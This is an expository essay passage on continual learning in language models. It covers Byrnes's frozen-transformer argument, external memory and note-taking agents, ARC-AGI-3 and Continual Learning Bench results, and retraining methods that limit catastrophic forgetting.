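To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines a transformer trained to predict each next move of a Deep Q-network as the network learns Breakout over a million iterations. Researchers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. It may reproduce the kind of play it has seen. But over the next ten million moves, the Q-network could keep improving until it played in ways the transformer had never seen. Byrnes thinks the frozen transformer could not improve like this, even if all ten million moves fit in its context.

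The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Byrnes defends but does not prove. He contrasts the transformer with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program and that no real computer could run. Solomonoff induction would eventually find Q-learning itself and keep running it, whereas a transformer can only approximate it as closely as a transformer with frozen weights allows. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of weight updates lead is to perform them, which means running the learning algorithm itself.

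### How much learning fits in a context window

Byrnes accepts that a frozen model can imitate a small amount of learning, and cites work from 2022 by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues. They showed that one layer of a transformer can give the answer that a simple model would give after one step of training. Suppose the simple model predicts y as w times x and starts with w at zero. The context contains two examples: when x is 1, y is 2, and when x is 2, y is 4. With a step size of 0.4, one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error gives

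w = (0.4 / 2) × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2

so the trained model predicts 6 when x is 3. A simplified attention layer never calculates w. It multiplies the new x by each earlier x, uses the results to weight the earlier values of y, and adds them up:

0.2 × (3×1×2 + 3×2×4) = 6

The two calculations are the same sum done in a different order, so the layer produces the trained model's answer even though none of its own weights have changed.

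Each further layer can imitate roughly one more step, so a transformer with a hundred layers could imitate about a hundred steps in one forward pass, and only for a model much smaller than itself. A longer context gives it more examples to use at each step but doesn't increase the number of steps. A Deep Q-network takes millions of steps, so this limit is a better reason to believe Byrnes's fourth premise than intuition alone.

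However, a language model makes a new forward pass for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that reasons in writing for a hundred thousand tokens can therefore do many more sequential steps of computation than its layers alone would allow. A researcher who debated the point with Byrnes argued that a model might come up with a new concept, write itself a good explanation, and then use the concept almost as if it were in the weights. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations it can easily use.

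Byrnes answers with another thought experiment, in which a developer trains a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed and then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Eigenvectors can't be understood without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices, and the frozen model has to work through all of this on every pass. It can reuse some of its earlier calculations, but its first layers receive the conclusions of its last layers only as words, so it has to interpret its own notes just as it interprets the textbooks. A human student would also be lost at first, but after a few weeks with the same books, her brain would have changed and she would understand them.

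Nobody in the debate had run this experiment. Byrnes's opponent agreed that current models would fail, but thought larger models with more reinforcement learning might pass. Byrnes points to indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars companies spend on training data and the trouble models have with unusual private codebases. This evidence fits his view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that models are not yet very good at using long, complicated texts, which more training might fix. The argument seems strongest where many new concepts depend on one another, and is much weaker for one or two new ideas that a good paragraph could explain.

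Byrnes borrows Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" for his most ambitious thought experiment. A country of human geniuses is sealed inside a datacenter, with a virtual world to live in, for the equivalent of a hundred years. By the end, they would have developed entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes doesn't believe that language models with frozen weights could do this, however long their context, because they would have to understand and extend whole fields that are missing from those weights. He thinks future models might match the humans over a single minute, since people learn very little in that time.

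Ordinary office work requires learning over periods somewhere between a minute and a century. Byrnes's sealed datacentre tests whether an AI can build new concepts over years, as an accountant does when she spots a pattern in returned goods that no manual describes. An assistant that only has to remember a client's year-end or one partner's preferences needs much less. Byrnes could therefore be entirely right about the datacentre, and a frozen model could still give most employers much of what they want.

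### An apparent counterexample

One experiment looks like a direct refutation of Byrnes. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer at DeepMind to imitate reinforcement learning itself. They ran ordinary learning algorithms on many tasks and saved the complete histories, from early fumbling to skilled play. The transformer then learned to predict each action from the history before it, by minimising

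L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

over every task and time step, where θ stands for the transformer's weights, a_t is the action, o_t is what the player currently observes, and h_{t−1} is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The recorded player improves as the history goes on. To predict its next action well, the transformer has to work out how good the player has become and what a slightly better one would do.

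After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the transformer new tasks. It improved from one attempt to the next using only its context, and needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. A transformer trained only on expert play did badly, which suggests that training on recordings of improvement mattered.

The tasks were very simple, though. In one, called Dark Room, the player must find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid. It knows its own position and receives a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal. Each of the 81 possible goals counts as a separate task. Soon after the paper appeared, critics pointed out that a transformer could do well by returning to wherever an earlier attempt had earned a reward, and otherwise wandering around. This would also explain why the transformer learned faster than the original algorithm, which had to store the location by gradually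 adjusting its weights. Another task added an invisible key and a door, which gives 6,561 combinations, but the player still has to remember only two places.

The best evidence for something more general comes from a gambling task with ten slot machines and a hundred pulls. During training, the odd-numbered machines were the likely winners 95 percent of the time. Laskin and colleagues reversed this for testing, and their transformer coped better than a rival method. It had evidently learned something about how to search, beyond which machines usually win. But the algorithm it imitated only keeps an average for each machine and adds a bonus for machines it has rarely tried. A transformer can compute these from a hundred results without imitating millions of weight updates. The experiment shows that a frozen model can carry out a small learning algorithm, which is consistent with Byrnes's argument.

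While discussing a later paper of the same kind, Byrnes proposed a harder test: cut off the recordings well before the original learner reached its best play, then see whether the imitator goes on to outperform everything it was shown. He had read three papers in this field and thought none demonstrated that kind of learning. A clear success would be strong evidence against his view.

### Models trained by reward

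Developers train current language models by reinforcement as well as imitation. Reinforcement can lead a model to behaviour that nobody demonstrated, and on long tasks it favours models that learn as they work. But the finished model is still a frozen transformer, so any limit on what a frozen transformer can compute applies however its weights were set. Byrnes extends his claim to reinforcement learning for this reason. The extended argument is about frozen transformers rather than imitation. It is also less secure, because models learn to reason in writing through reinforcement, and written reasoning is the most promising way around the limit on steps.

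One reader objected that ten years earlier the same argument would have seemed to show that no transformer could imitate an expert programmer through eight hours of work, which includes learning an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of non-stop reading, could do the job without learning anything new. He may be right, but this makes his claim hard to refute, because he can attribute any success to what the model already knew.

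A reader of Patel's December essay suggested a fairer test, which is to check whether models trained in more practice environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release, with no further training. If they do, and the effect keeps growing as developers add environments, the training in advance that Patel criticises might be teaching models how to learn.

### What follows if Byrnes is right

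Byrnes's essay covers only models with frozen weights. If a developer adds a loop that collects experience and regularly trains the model on it, the second premise no longer holds. Byrnes says such systems are outside the essay's scope, and grants that they would count as continual learning by his own standard. He does believe they would fail. In his replies to readers, he says a closed system of language models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights, but he doesn't argue for this there. When a reader brought up a recent system that seemed to make progress in mathematics in roughly this way, he noted that it relied on software to check its proofs, and said we would have to wait and see about the wider question.

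The economic view is therefore compatible with Byrnes's argument, because it assumes that companies would update the weights. The argument counts much more strongly against the idea that longer contexts and better notes will be enough for everything. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar diagnosis but is more hopeful, arguing that recent research on updating weights may put continual learning closer than most people assume.

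### Sutton and Javed on updating the weights

Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed, with whom he founded Oak Lab, claim that existing ways of updating weights are inadequate. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they begin with the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains so many other minds. Every model is therefore a rough approximation, and it works best when tuned to the part of the world it is in. Since that part keeps changing, the model has to keep learning, however much it knew at the start.

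The interviewers objected that developers can generate as much artificial training data as they like, and that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build those simulations and correct them whenever they didn't match real roads. To train a drone to fly by echolocation, he said, experts would first have to work out what its training data should look like. He would rather have the drone learn from its own flights. Patel made much the same point about the macrophages. Both arguments are partly about cost, since a simulation that is expensive to build is a practical obstacle.

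An interviewer then asked Javed whether the gap was in the algorithms or only in deployment, infrastructure and data privacy, which is close to the question that divides the technical and economic views. "It's absolutely an algorithmic gap," Javed answered. If a developer updates a whole model on a single new example, the update damages what the model knew before. Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and training on it in one large batch. That works for a shared product, but Javed wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific, without competing with 100,000 other people over what it should learn. Most uses supply a single stream of experience, and simple updates on such a stream are destructive. By this account, Cursor's success depended on having many users who wanted roughly the same thing, so it is weak evidence of what money could do for an accounting firm.

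Sutton nevertheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The first part of his solution is to give each weight its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves in response to an error. In the simplest form of training, all the weights share one step size, α, and each changes by −α times its gradient, which measures how the error changes with that weight. Suppose a new tax example produces a gradient of 1 for two weights, one that matters for tax and another that matters for invoices. If α is 0.1, both weights fall by 0.1. If the tax weight instead has a step size of 0.1 and the invoice weight has one of 0.0001, the network can learn the tax rule and leave its handling of invoices almost untouched. It is hard to know which weights should move, so Sutton wants the algorithm to learn the step sizes too.

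The second part is to keep adding new units with random weights and let training test whether they are useful, as in continual backpropagation, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*. Javed doesn't think a developer could simply start updating an existing language model this way. The step sizes have to be learned along with everything else, so the developer would need to train a new model from scratch. He also says that researchers explored similar ideas between about 2016 and 2018, but only in limited settings, and that nobody has tried them in the general case. So there is still no method that works on one stream of experience for any kind of task. If the test is whether someone has shown that it works, the barrier is technical, even though Sutton believes he has most of the pieces.

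Solving forgetting would also be only an early step. It is the second of twelve steps in the research plan Sutton published in 2022, and much of the later half concerns abstractions. Javed gives the example of elite athletes, who often invent their own words for very specific things they do, using concepts nobody taught them. He says the ability to form new abstractions and plan with them is "totally missing" from current systems. This is close to what Byrnes means by real learning, but Sutton and Javed reach it from a concrete research programme.

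### Sutskever and Liu

Ilya Sutskever also agreed with Patel on the podcast in late 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a serious bottleneck, as Transformer reported. He emphasised the problem of generalisation, in that models apply what they have learned to new situations much less reliably than people do. If he is right, preventing models from forgetting would not be enough. The accounting assistant might always remember that a partner wanted one estimate traced to its source document, and still not infer that she would want the same for the next client's leases.

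Google's Nested Learning design updates some layers quickly and others slowly, so that new information can enter without erasing the old. Bing Liu told Transformer that the idea was not new and that it was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu also objected that people still have to prepare the data, feed it to the model in neat packages, and work out which parts of the model should change and when, and that if several parts are learning at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

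Google's tests did not address most of these problems. They showed that the design forgot less, but not that it could learn new skills in real-world settings. The largest version had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model has. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that what he had presented was enough.

### How deep the barrier goes

These people disagree about how much of the present method would have to be replaced. Patel claims the least. He says that an ability is missing and that he can't see how to add it, but he expects companies to get there gradually. Liu goes further. He lists several separate problems and thinks that even a new design has left them unsolved. Sutskever thinks the fault is in how models learn from examples in general, so it would affect any update, however carefully a company made it. Sutton and Javed would replace the learning rule and start again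 with a new model. Byrnes goes furthest, at least in the views he holds beyond those in his essay. He doubts that any arrangement of language models could develop new concepts and learn them permanently, even if their weights changed.

The size of the change each of them wants has little to do with how long he expects the problem to last. Patel asks for the smallest change, but in June 2025 he gave only even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does. Byrnes expects that someone will invent a real continual learning algorithm sooner or later. Sutton wants to replace far more than Patel does, yet he told Sequoia Capital that he hoped to have a "massively superior" form of continual deep learning within a couple of years, and that the whole programme was within reach.

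Sutton has a company to fund and was speaking on an investor's podcast, so his schedule deserves some scepticism. But his position shows that someone can think the barrier is technical without being pessimistic about it. Economics would still matter if his algorithm worked in small networks, because a company would have to train a large model from scratch to test it at that scale, while its existing models were selling well.

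## The case that memory outside the model will be enough

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, Nathan Lambert argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that clever people neglect more useful work for it. He expects somebody to solve it eventually, but thinks the solution will be a new type of AI rather than an improvement to today's language models, which can keep getting better without it in the meantime.

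If Lambert is right, it matters much less whether economics or a technical barrier keeps the weights frozen. Even if the barrier to updating them is technical, the obstacles to giving employers what they want would be practical, because longer contexts, better notes and stronger models all come from methods that developers already use.

### Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Patel

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (thezvi, 2025) attributed much of the trouble in Patel's examples to "Skill Issue", meaning that the user hasn't yet worked out how to use the tool. To stop a model losing Patel's prose style between sessions, thezvi suggested collecting paragraphs that Patel had rewritten and putting them in the context at the start of each session. To stop Claude Code undoing an optimisation, he suggested explaining the reason for it in a code comment, where the model will see it before changing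 anything. He said he didn't know whether this worked yet.

thezvi's answer to the saxophone comparison is weaker. He points out that a teacher of language models can write millions of tokens of notes, build tools, and send in the same student in the same mental state as often as she likes. He was confident that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone essentially perfectly. But if he wrote the program, he would be doing most of the learning. The example helps his case only if the model can write the program itself and correct it after listening to the result.

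thezvi also compared what people invest in the two kinds of worker. Many employees cost more than they earn for years, and a doctor needs most of a decade of training after college. Against that, the time Patel had put into his tools was small. thezvi didn't think Patel should have spent more, since better models were coming, which is the economic view again. He accepted that continual learning was unsolved and that memory and adapters would not bring "radical changes", though he thought they could handle the preferences Patel cared about. He was inclined to bet against Patel's even odds on 2032 for human-level learning on the job, and expected it sooner.

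In a comment that thezvi quoted, Greenblatt argued that something other than a lack of continual learning was holding models back in mid-2025. Models doing software engineering by themselves could not yet match a person who had three hours, and a new employee learns little about a company in that time. He also thought it plausible that better continual learning would come from building on in-context learning.

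### Amodei on longer contexts

Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, contains the most direct defence of long contexts by someone who runs an AI company. Amodei described in-context learning as something like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". A model can take in about a million words at once, which a person would need days or weeks to read. He thought in-context learning, together with the broad knowledge from training, might be enough for his "country of geniuses", though he wasn't sure.

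Patel asked when a model would be as useful as a video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes. Amodei answered that the model would look at the earlier interviews, the history of edits and what viewers had written online, question Patel and his staff, and then do the job. The model would learn Patel's tastes mainly by reading, rather than through practice as the editor did. That should work where the record shows why an edit was good, but less well where it shows only that somebody made it.

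Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed in roughly the same range since. He added that people reported models getting worse at using very long contexts. Amodei replied that a model may do badly on long texts because its developer trained it on short ones. He considered the remaining obstacles engineering problems, though he no longer followed the details.

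Even a much longer window would fill up. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that argues for the same approach, gives an example, with invented numbers, of a model that does ten tasks a day and uses 500,000 tokens on each. The model would produce five million tokens of raw history a day, so a window of 100 million tokens would hold only twenty days. To work for six months, the model would have to select what to keep.

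### How an agent keeps notes, and where it goes wrong

An agent is a model that takes actions through software, such as running a search or editing a file. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* cites Andrej Karpathy's comparison of an agent to a computer, where the model is the processor and the context window is its fast, temporary memory. Notes and documents would be the disk. The idea of storing memory in notes is older than the current products. *CLIN* (2023) describes an agent, built on a frozen model, that practised tasks in a simulated world, such as turning water into steam. After each attempt, one part of the system wrote down what had helped and which actions had failed. Before each move in the next attempt, another part picked out the notes that seemed relevant.

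Suppose the accounting assistant spends a morning on a client's reconciliation. As the context fills, the system has to shorten it. It can drop the oldest text, or it can have the model summarize the context and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Either method can lose information that matters later, as Patel found.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* divides the notes a model writes after a job into short memories, which stay in the context permanently, and longer documentation, which the model opens only when it needs it. For example, "This partner wants every estimate traced to a source" is a memory, while a full account of how the assistant reconciled the ledger is documentation. In the essay's example, a task that uses 500,000 tokens leaves 1,000 tokens of memories. The model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know, which means separating what it read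 during the job from what is already in its weights. It must also guess how that copy will interpret the notes. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory often stored useless information.

The system then has to find the right note. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, describes a typical procedure. After each attempt, software converts summaries of the problem, the solution and the reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same with the description of the next task, finds the past attempts with the closest vectors, and puts their summaries at the start of the prompt, along with whether each attempt succeeded. This works well when the new problem resembles the old one on the surface. A lesson about returned goods at a furniture shop might be what the assistant needs to value a clothing company's inventory, but a search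 based on similar descriptions could easily miss it.

A reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* recommended having the model search more actively, by writing small programs to look through a long text and calling copies of itself to read parts of it. The reader said this improved results on long texts at a similar median cost, but took several times as long.

A note can also do harm after the system finds it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that earlier models relied too heavily on memories, and that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, still tended to bring up irrelevant notes. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns a repair rule from one kind of bug and stores it in a shared memory. The rule may then appear in its instructions for quite different bugs. At the accounting firm, one partner's preferences might turn up in another partner's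 files. The weights don't change, but the assistant can still get worse at work it used to do well, so external memory can cause interference too.

Finally, someone or something has to correct old notes. If a tax threshold changes, the assistant must find every note that relies on the old figure. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026), a technical report from the company RELAI, found that successive improvements to an agent added up only when the process also checked that the agent hadn't lost existing abilities. Without that check, the process tended toward shortcuts that didn't generalise.

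*Prosaic Continual Learning* attributes most of these failures to models not yet being good enough at writing and using notes, and suggests training them to do this better. A model would do a task and write notes, then fresh copies of it would attempt other tasks with those notes in their context. Most of these tasks would be similar to the first, but some would be unrelated, so that the copies also learned when to ignore a note. The reward would depend on how well they all did, minus a penalty for long notes. The proposal is a sketch, and as far as its author knew, nobody had tried it. The method uses ordinary reinforcement learning, so if it worked, bad note-taking would be a practical obstacle.

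The same essay works out how long such an assistant could run. A window of one million tokens, with 500,000 set aside for the current task, leaves 500,000 for memories. That space would last 50 days at 10,000 tokens a day, or 500 days at 1,000 a day. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can read the old notes, shorten them and carry on.

### Learning a game in ten minutes

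The most impressive result for frozen models with such aids comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, and an AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from September 2026, each from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compact the history when it gets long. Astra scored 99.9 percent with that harness.

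Many reports compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the newer model's 62.7 percent. The newer model gained 55 points with the same simple kind of notes, and better context management added another 37. The 55-point gain is good evidence for Lambert's view that stronger base models will learn better without any special method for updating weights.

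*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an earlier test of similar settings on Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing its features at their best, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also found a large effect. With OpenAI's features on, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning setting, including "none". With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent.

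Astra took unusual notes, inventing a compact, code-like shorthand for each game to record where objects were and which moves had to happen in what order. In a separate test, where it could also run code, it began one maze game by writing a program to find its way around. It then added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Although the model was frozen, it built on its earlier work by keeping the results in files.

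Still, this was learning on a short timescale. ARC Prize's human testers tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, or ten minutes per game. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, so it can learn at least as efficiently as people do over about ten minutes of play. The notes last for one game, and the scores don't show whether playing twenty games would help with the twenty-first. ARC Prize also stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. For the accounting firm, the result suggests that an assistant could quickly learn to use unfamiliar software, but it gives little evidence of whether the assistant would get better at audits over a year.

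### Improvement over a series of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that. It has series of related problems in six fields: software engineering, radio-signal monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. Each series has a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through the problems. Specialists in each field checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help.

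In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices appear in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

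A strong model might do well on all this without learning anything, so the researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting every problem afresh. They defined the normalised gain as

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system averages 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25 percent. The best system's gain was also about 25 percent.

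The table shows selected results. "Full history" means the system kept the whole record in its context. In the notepad system, the model edited its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracted memories and retrieved the ten most relevant, and ACE maintained a playbook that it updated after each problem. The reward column compares each system with GPT-5.4 working without experience, so a negative figure means the system did worse than GPT-5.4 did without experience.

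| Memory | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.50 |
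| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 | $7.60 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.80 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | $15.20 |

Keeping the full history generally worked better than note-taking, although Mem0 matched it for GPT-5.4. This supports Amodei's emphasis on longer contexts, but the full history fit only because each series had just tens of problems. Over months of work it would no longer fit, and the assistant would have to rely on the kind of notes that generally did worse here. Rereading a long history also costs money every time.

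The results also suggest that learning from experience does not always improve with the base model. Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and cheaper of the two Google models, gained much more from experience than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than Claude Sonnet 4.6, though their margins of error overlap.

Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In the disease series, coincidences in the data seemed to mislead them, and no system found the underlying structure, although the specialists had judged it learnable. Asawa and colleagues also measured how well each system did just after the environment changed, before it had any new feedback. ACE and the full-history version of GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried over the most but was slower to adapt to new conditions, so the old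 trade-off between stability and plasticity also appears in written notes.

The models in the table came out between December 2025 and April 2026, and Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that newer ones might score considerably higher. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any system that changes its weights, so the low scores don't show that changing the weights would help. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* compared systems that retrieve information with systems that train on it, using news events, changes to programming interfaces and users' changing preferences, and found systematic failures in both.

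How much memory helps also depends on whether later tasks build on earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on series of coding, research and reasoning tasks. Some series were designed so that later tasks reused solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while others didn't guarantee any reuse. In the series designed for reuse, memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new things. In the other series, and on tasks held back for testing, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made an agent worse. An accounting assistant might therefore do well on the second year's audit of the same client, but its notes might help little with a new client, or even do some harm.

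### Information and skill

The most serious objection to external memory is that more information does not necessarily bring more skill. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning mostly recombines ideas a model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. Byrnes's argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* also supports the objection. Even *Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that notes don't make a model more intelligent, and relies on the next model for that.

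But the essay's reply has some force. People don't become better at abstract reasoning after early adulthood either, but employers still value experience because workers keep gaining knowledge. An accountant who joins a new firm brings most of her skill with her but has to learn about the clients, the partners and how the firm does things. If this is most of what she learns in her first year, a model with broad training and good notes could learn it too. Patel doubts that most workplaces have recorded much of it.

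A partner's unwritten preferences are harder to store than a fact, but nobody has to state them as rules. The assistant can keep her corrected drafts and reread them before starting work, as thezvi proposed for Patel's prose. But if each of 300 corrections takes 20,000 tokens to understand, the set comes to six million tokens, several times what current context windows hold. The assistant must then choose among the drafts or summarise them, and it may lose the details that would have shown what the partner wanted.

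However, the objection about skill doesn't explain most of the failures on Continual Learning Bench. Column names, price formats and radio frequencies are information that a good page of notes could hold. Current systems that capture only a quarter of the available improvement are doing badly at what external memory is supposed to do well, but training might improve their note-taking.

The accountant who notices a pattern in returned goods is a harder case, because she has nothing to write down until she has had the idea. Astra's shorthand shows that a frozen model can invent something useful during a game and then work with it. But none of these tests runs long enough to show whether a model could keep refining such an idea through a year of files.

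## Whether a model can be retrained on new experience without losing old skills

An assistant that can't learn a skill from its notes might learn it through further training. The main objection is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton considers this curable. Since late 2025, several research groups have measured how much language models forget under different retraining methods.

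### How new training damages old abilities

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and outputs w for every input. The correct output is 2 for invoices and 4 for tax returns, and the loss is the square of the error. After training on invoices, w is 2, so the invoice loss is 0 and the tax loss is 4. The developer then trains on tax returns alone, with a step size of 0.1. The gradient of the tax loss is 2 × (2 − 4) = −4, so w rises to 2.4. The tax loss falls to 2.56, and the invoice loss rises to 0.16. After ten steps, w is about 3.79, the tax loss is below 0.05, and the invoice loss is about 3.2.

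One weight can't serve both tasks, so suppose the network has a second weight, v, that is used only for tax returns. It now answers w for invoices and w + v for tax returns, and it gets both right with w = 2 and v = 2. But if it starts at w = 2 and v = 0 and trains on tax returns alone, the tax error changes both weights by the same amount, and they end up at w = 3 and v = 1. The tax answers are then correct, but the invoice answers are off by 1. The network had room for both skills, but the tax loss is zero at either setting, and training stopped at the one nearer its starting point.

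A large language model has billions of weights, and presumably many settings of those weights would handle a new task. Most remedies for forgetting steer training toward a setting that also handles the old tasks.

### Old data and important weights

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the example, the loss becomes (w − 2)² + (w + v − 4)², and its only minimum is at w = 2 and v = 2. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) calls replay popular and effective, but objects that the data to rehearse grows as a model gains experience. If a firm retrained its assistant every week from the same base model on all the data collected so far, it would process 1,378 weeks' worth of data in a year instead of 52. The firm could save money by rehearsing only a sample of the old data.

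A firm that fine-tunes an open model usually doesn't have the text from which the model learned grammar, law and arithmetic, which makes replay harder. Even the developer has to choose what to rehearse from several rounds of pre-training, fine-tuning and alignment, which Lin and colleagues describe as increasingly delicate. Still, where the old data exists, developers can address forgetting by paying for the computing that replay requires, so forgetting is a practical obstacle in those cases.

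Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old data during the new training. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

penalty = (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, θᵢ is its value now, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the old task depends on weight i. Changing v has no effect on invoices, so its F is zero and it can change freely, while the penalty holds w close to 2.

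The method assumes that changes to important weights cause forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this in a small image-recognition network trained many times with different settings. The total change in the weights accounted for 34 percent of the variation in forgetting. Scaling each change by the weight's Fisher information raised that to 58 percent, which still leaves a lot unexplained. Some small changes caused a good deal of forgetting, although some large ones caused none.

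### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, went further and left nearly all the weights unchanged. They replaced part of one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots, each holding 1,024 trainable numbers. For every token, the layer looks up the few slots that best match the text and combines their contents.

Training all the slots that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of them do general work such as handling grammar. The researchers therefore scored each slot by how specific it was to the new material:

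score = (slot's share of lookups in this batch) × log( / (background batches that use the slot + 1))

The method gave a slot a higher score if the new fact used it often and few of 1,000 background batches of ordinary web text used it. For each fact, it updated only the 500 highest-scoring slots, or 0.05 percent of the table. Suppose one slot receives 2 percent of the lookups for a new fact and appears in 9 background batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1,001 / 10), or about 0.09. Another slot receives 5 percent of the lookups but appears in 999 background batches, so its score is almost zero. Training changes the first slot but not the second, although the new fact uses the second more.

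The researchers then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They measured forgetting with a separate set of general-knowledge questions. The model's score on these fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning, 71 percent after LoRA, and 11 percent after sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, also one at a time, and again forgot much less with the sparse method.

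The LoRA figure shows that an attached adapter can damage the model's other abilities nearly as badly as full fine-tuning, though a firm can always remove the adapter.

The result is less impressive than the percentages suggest. The ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on the general-knowledge questions before this training, so it had little ability to lose. The memory table was also present from pre-training onward, whereas existing models don't have one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) addresses this by adding memory layers to already trained models. It reports minimal forgetting with sparse updates, while full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged performance on school mathematics problems. The models also learned only facts, which document search already handles fairly well. Lin and colleagues want agents to improve at coding through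 experience, but leave that and larger models to future work.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

*RL's Razor* tries to explain why one common way of training a model erodes old skills more than another. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. When both methods did similarly well on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them considerably.

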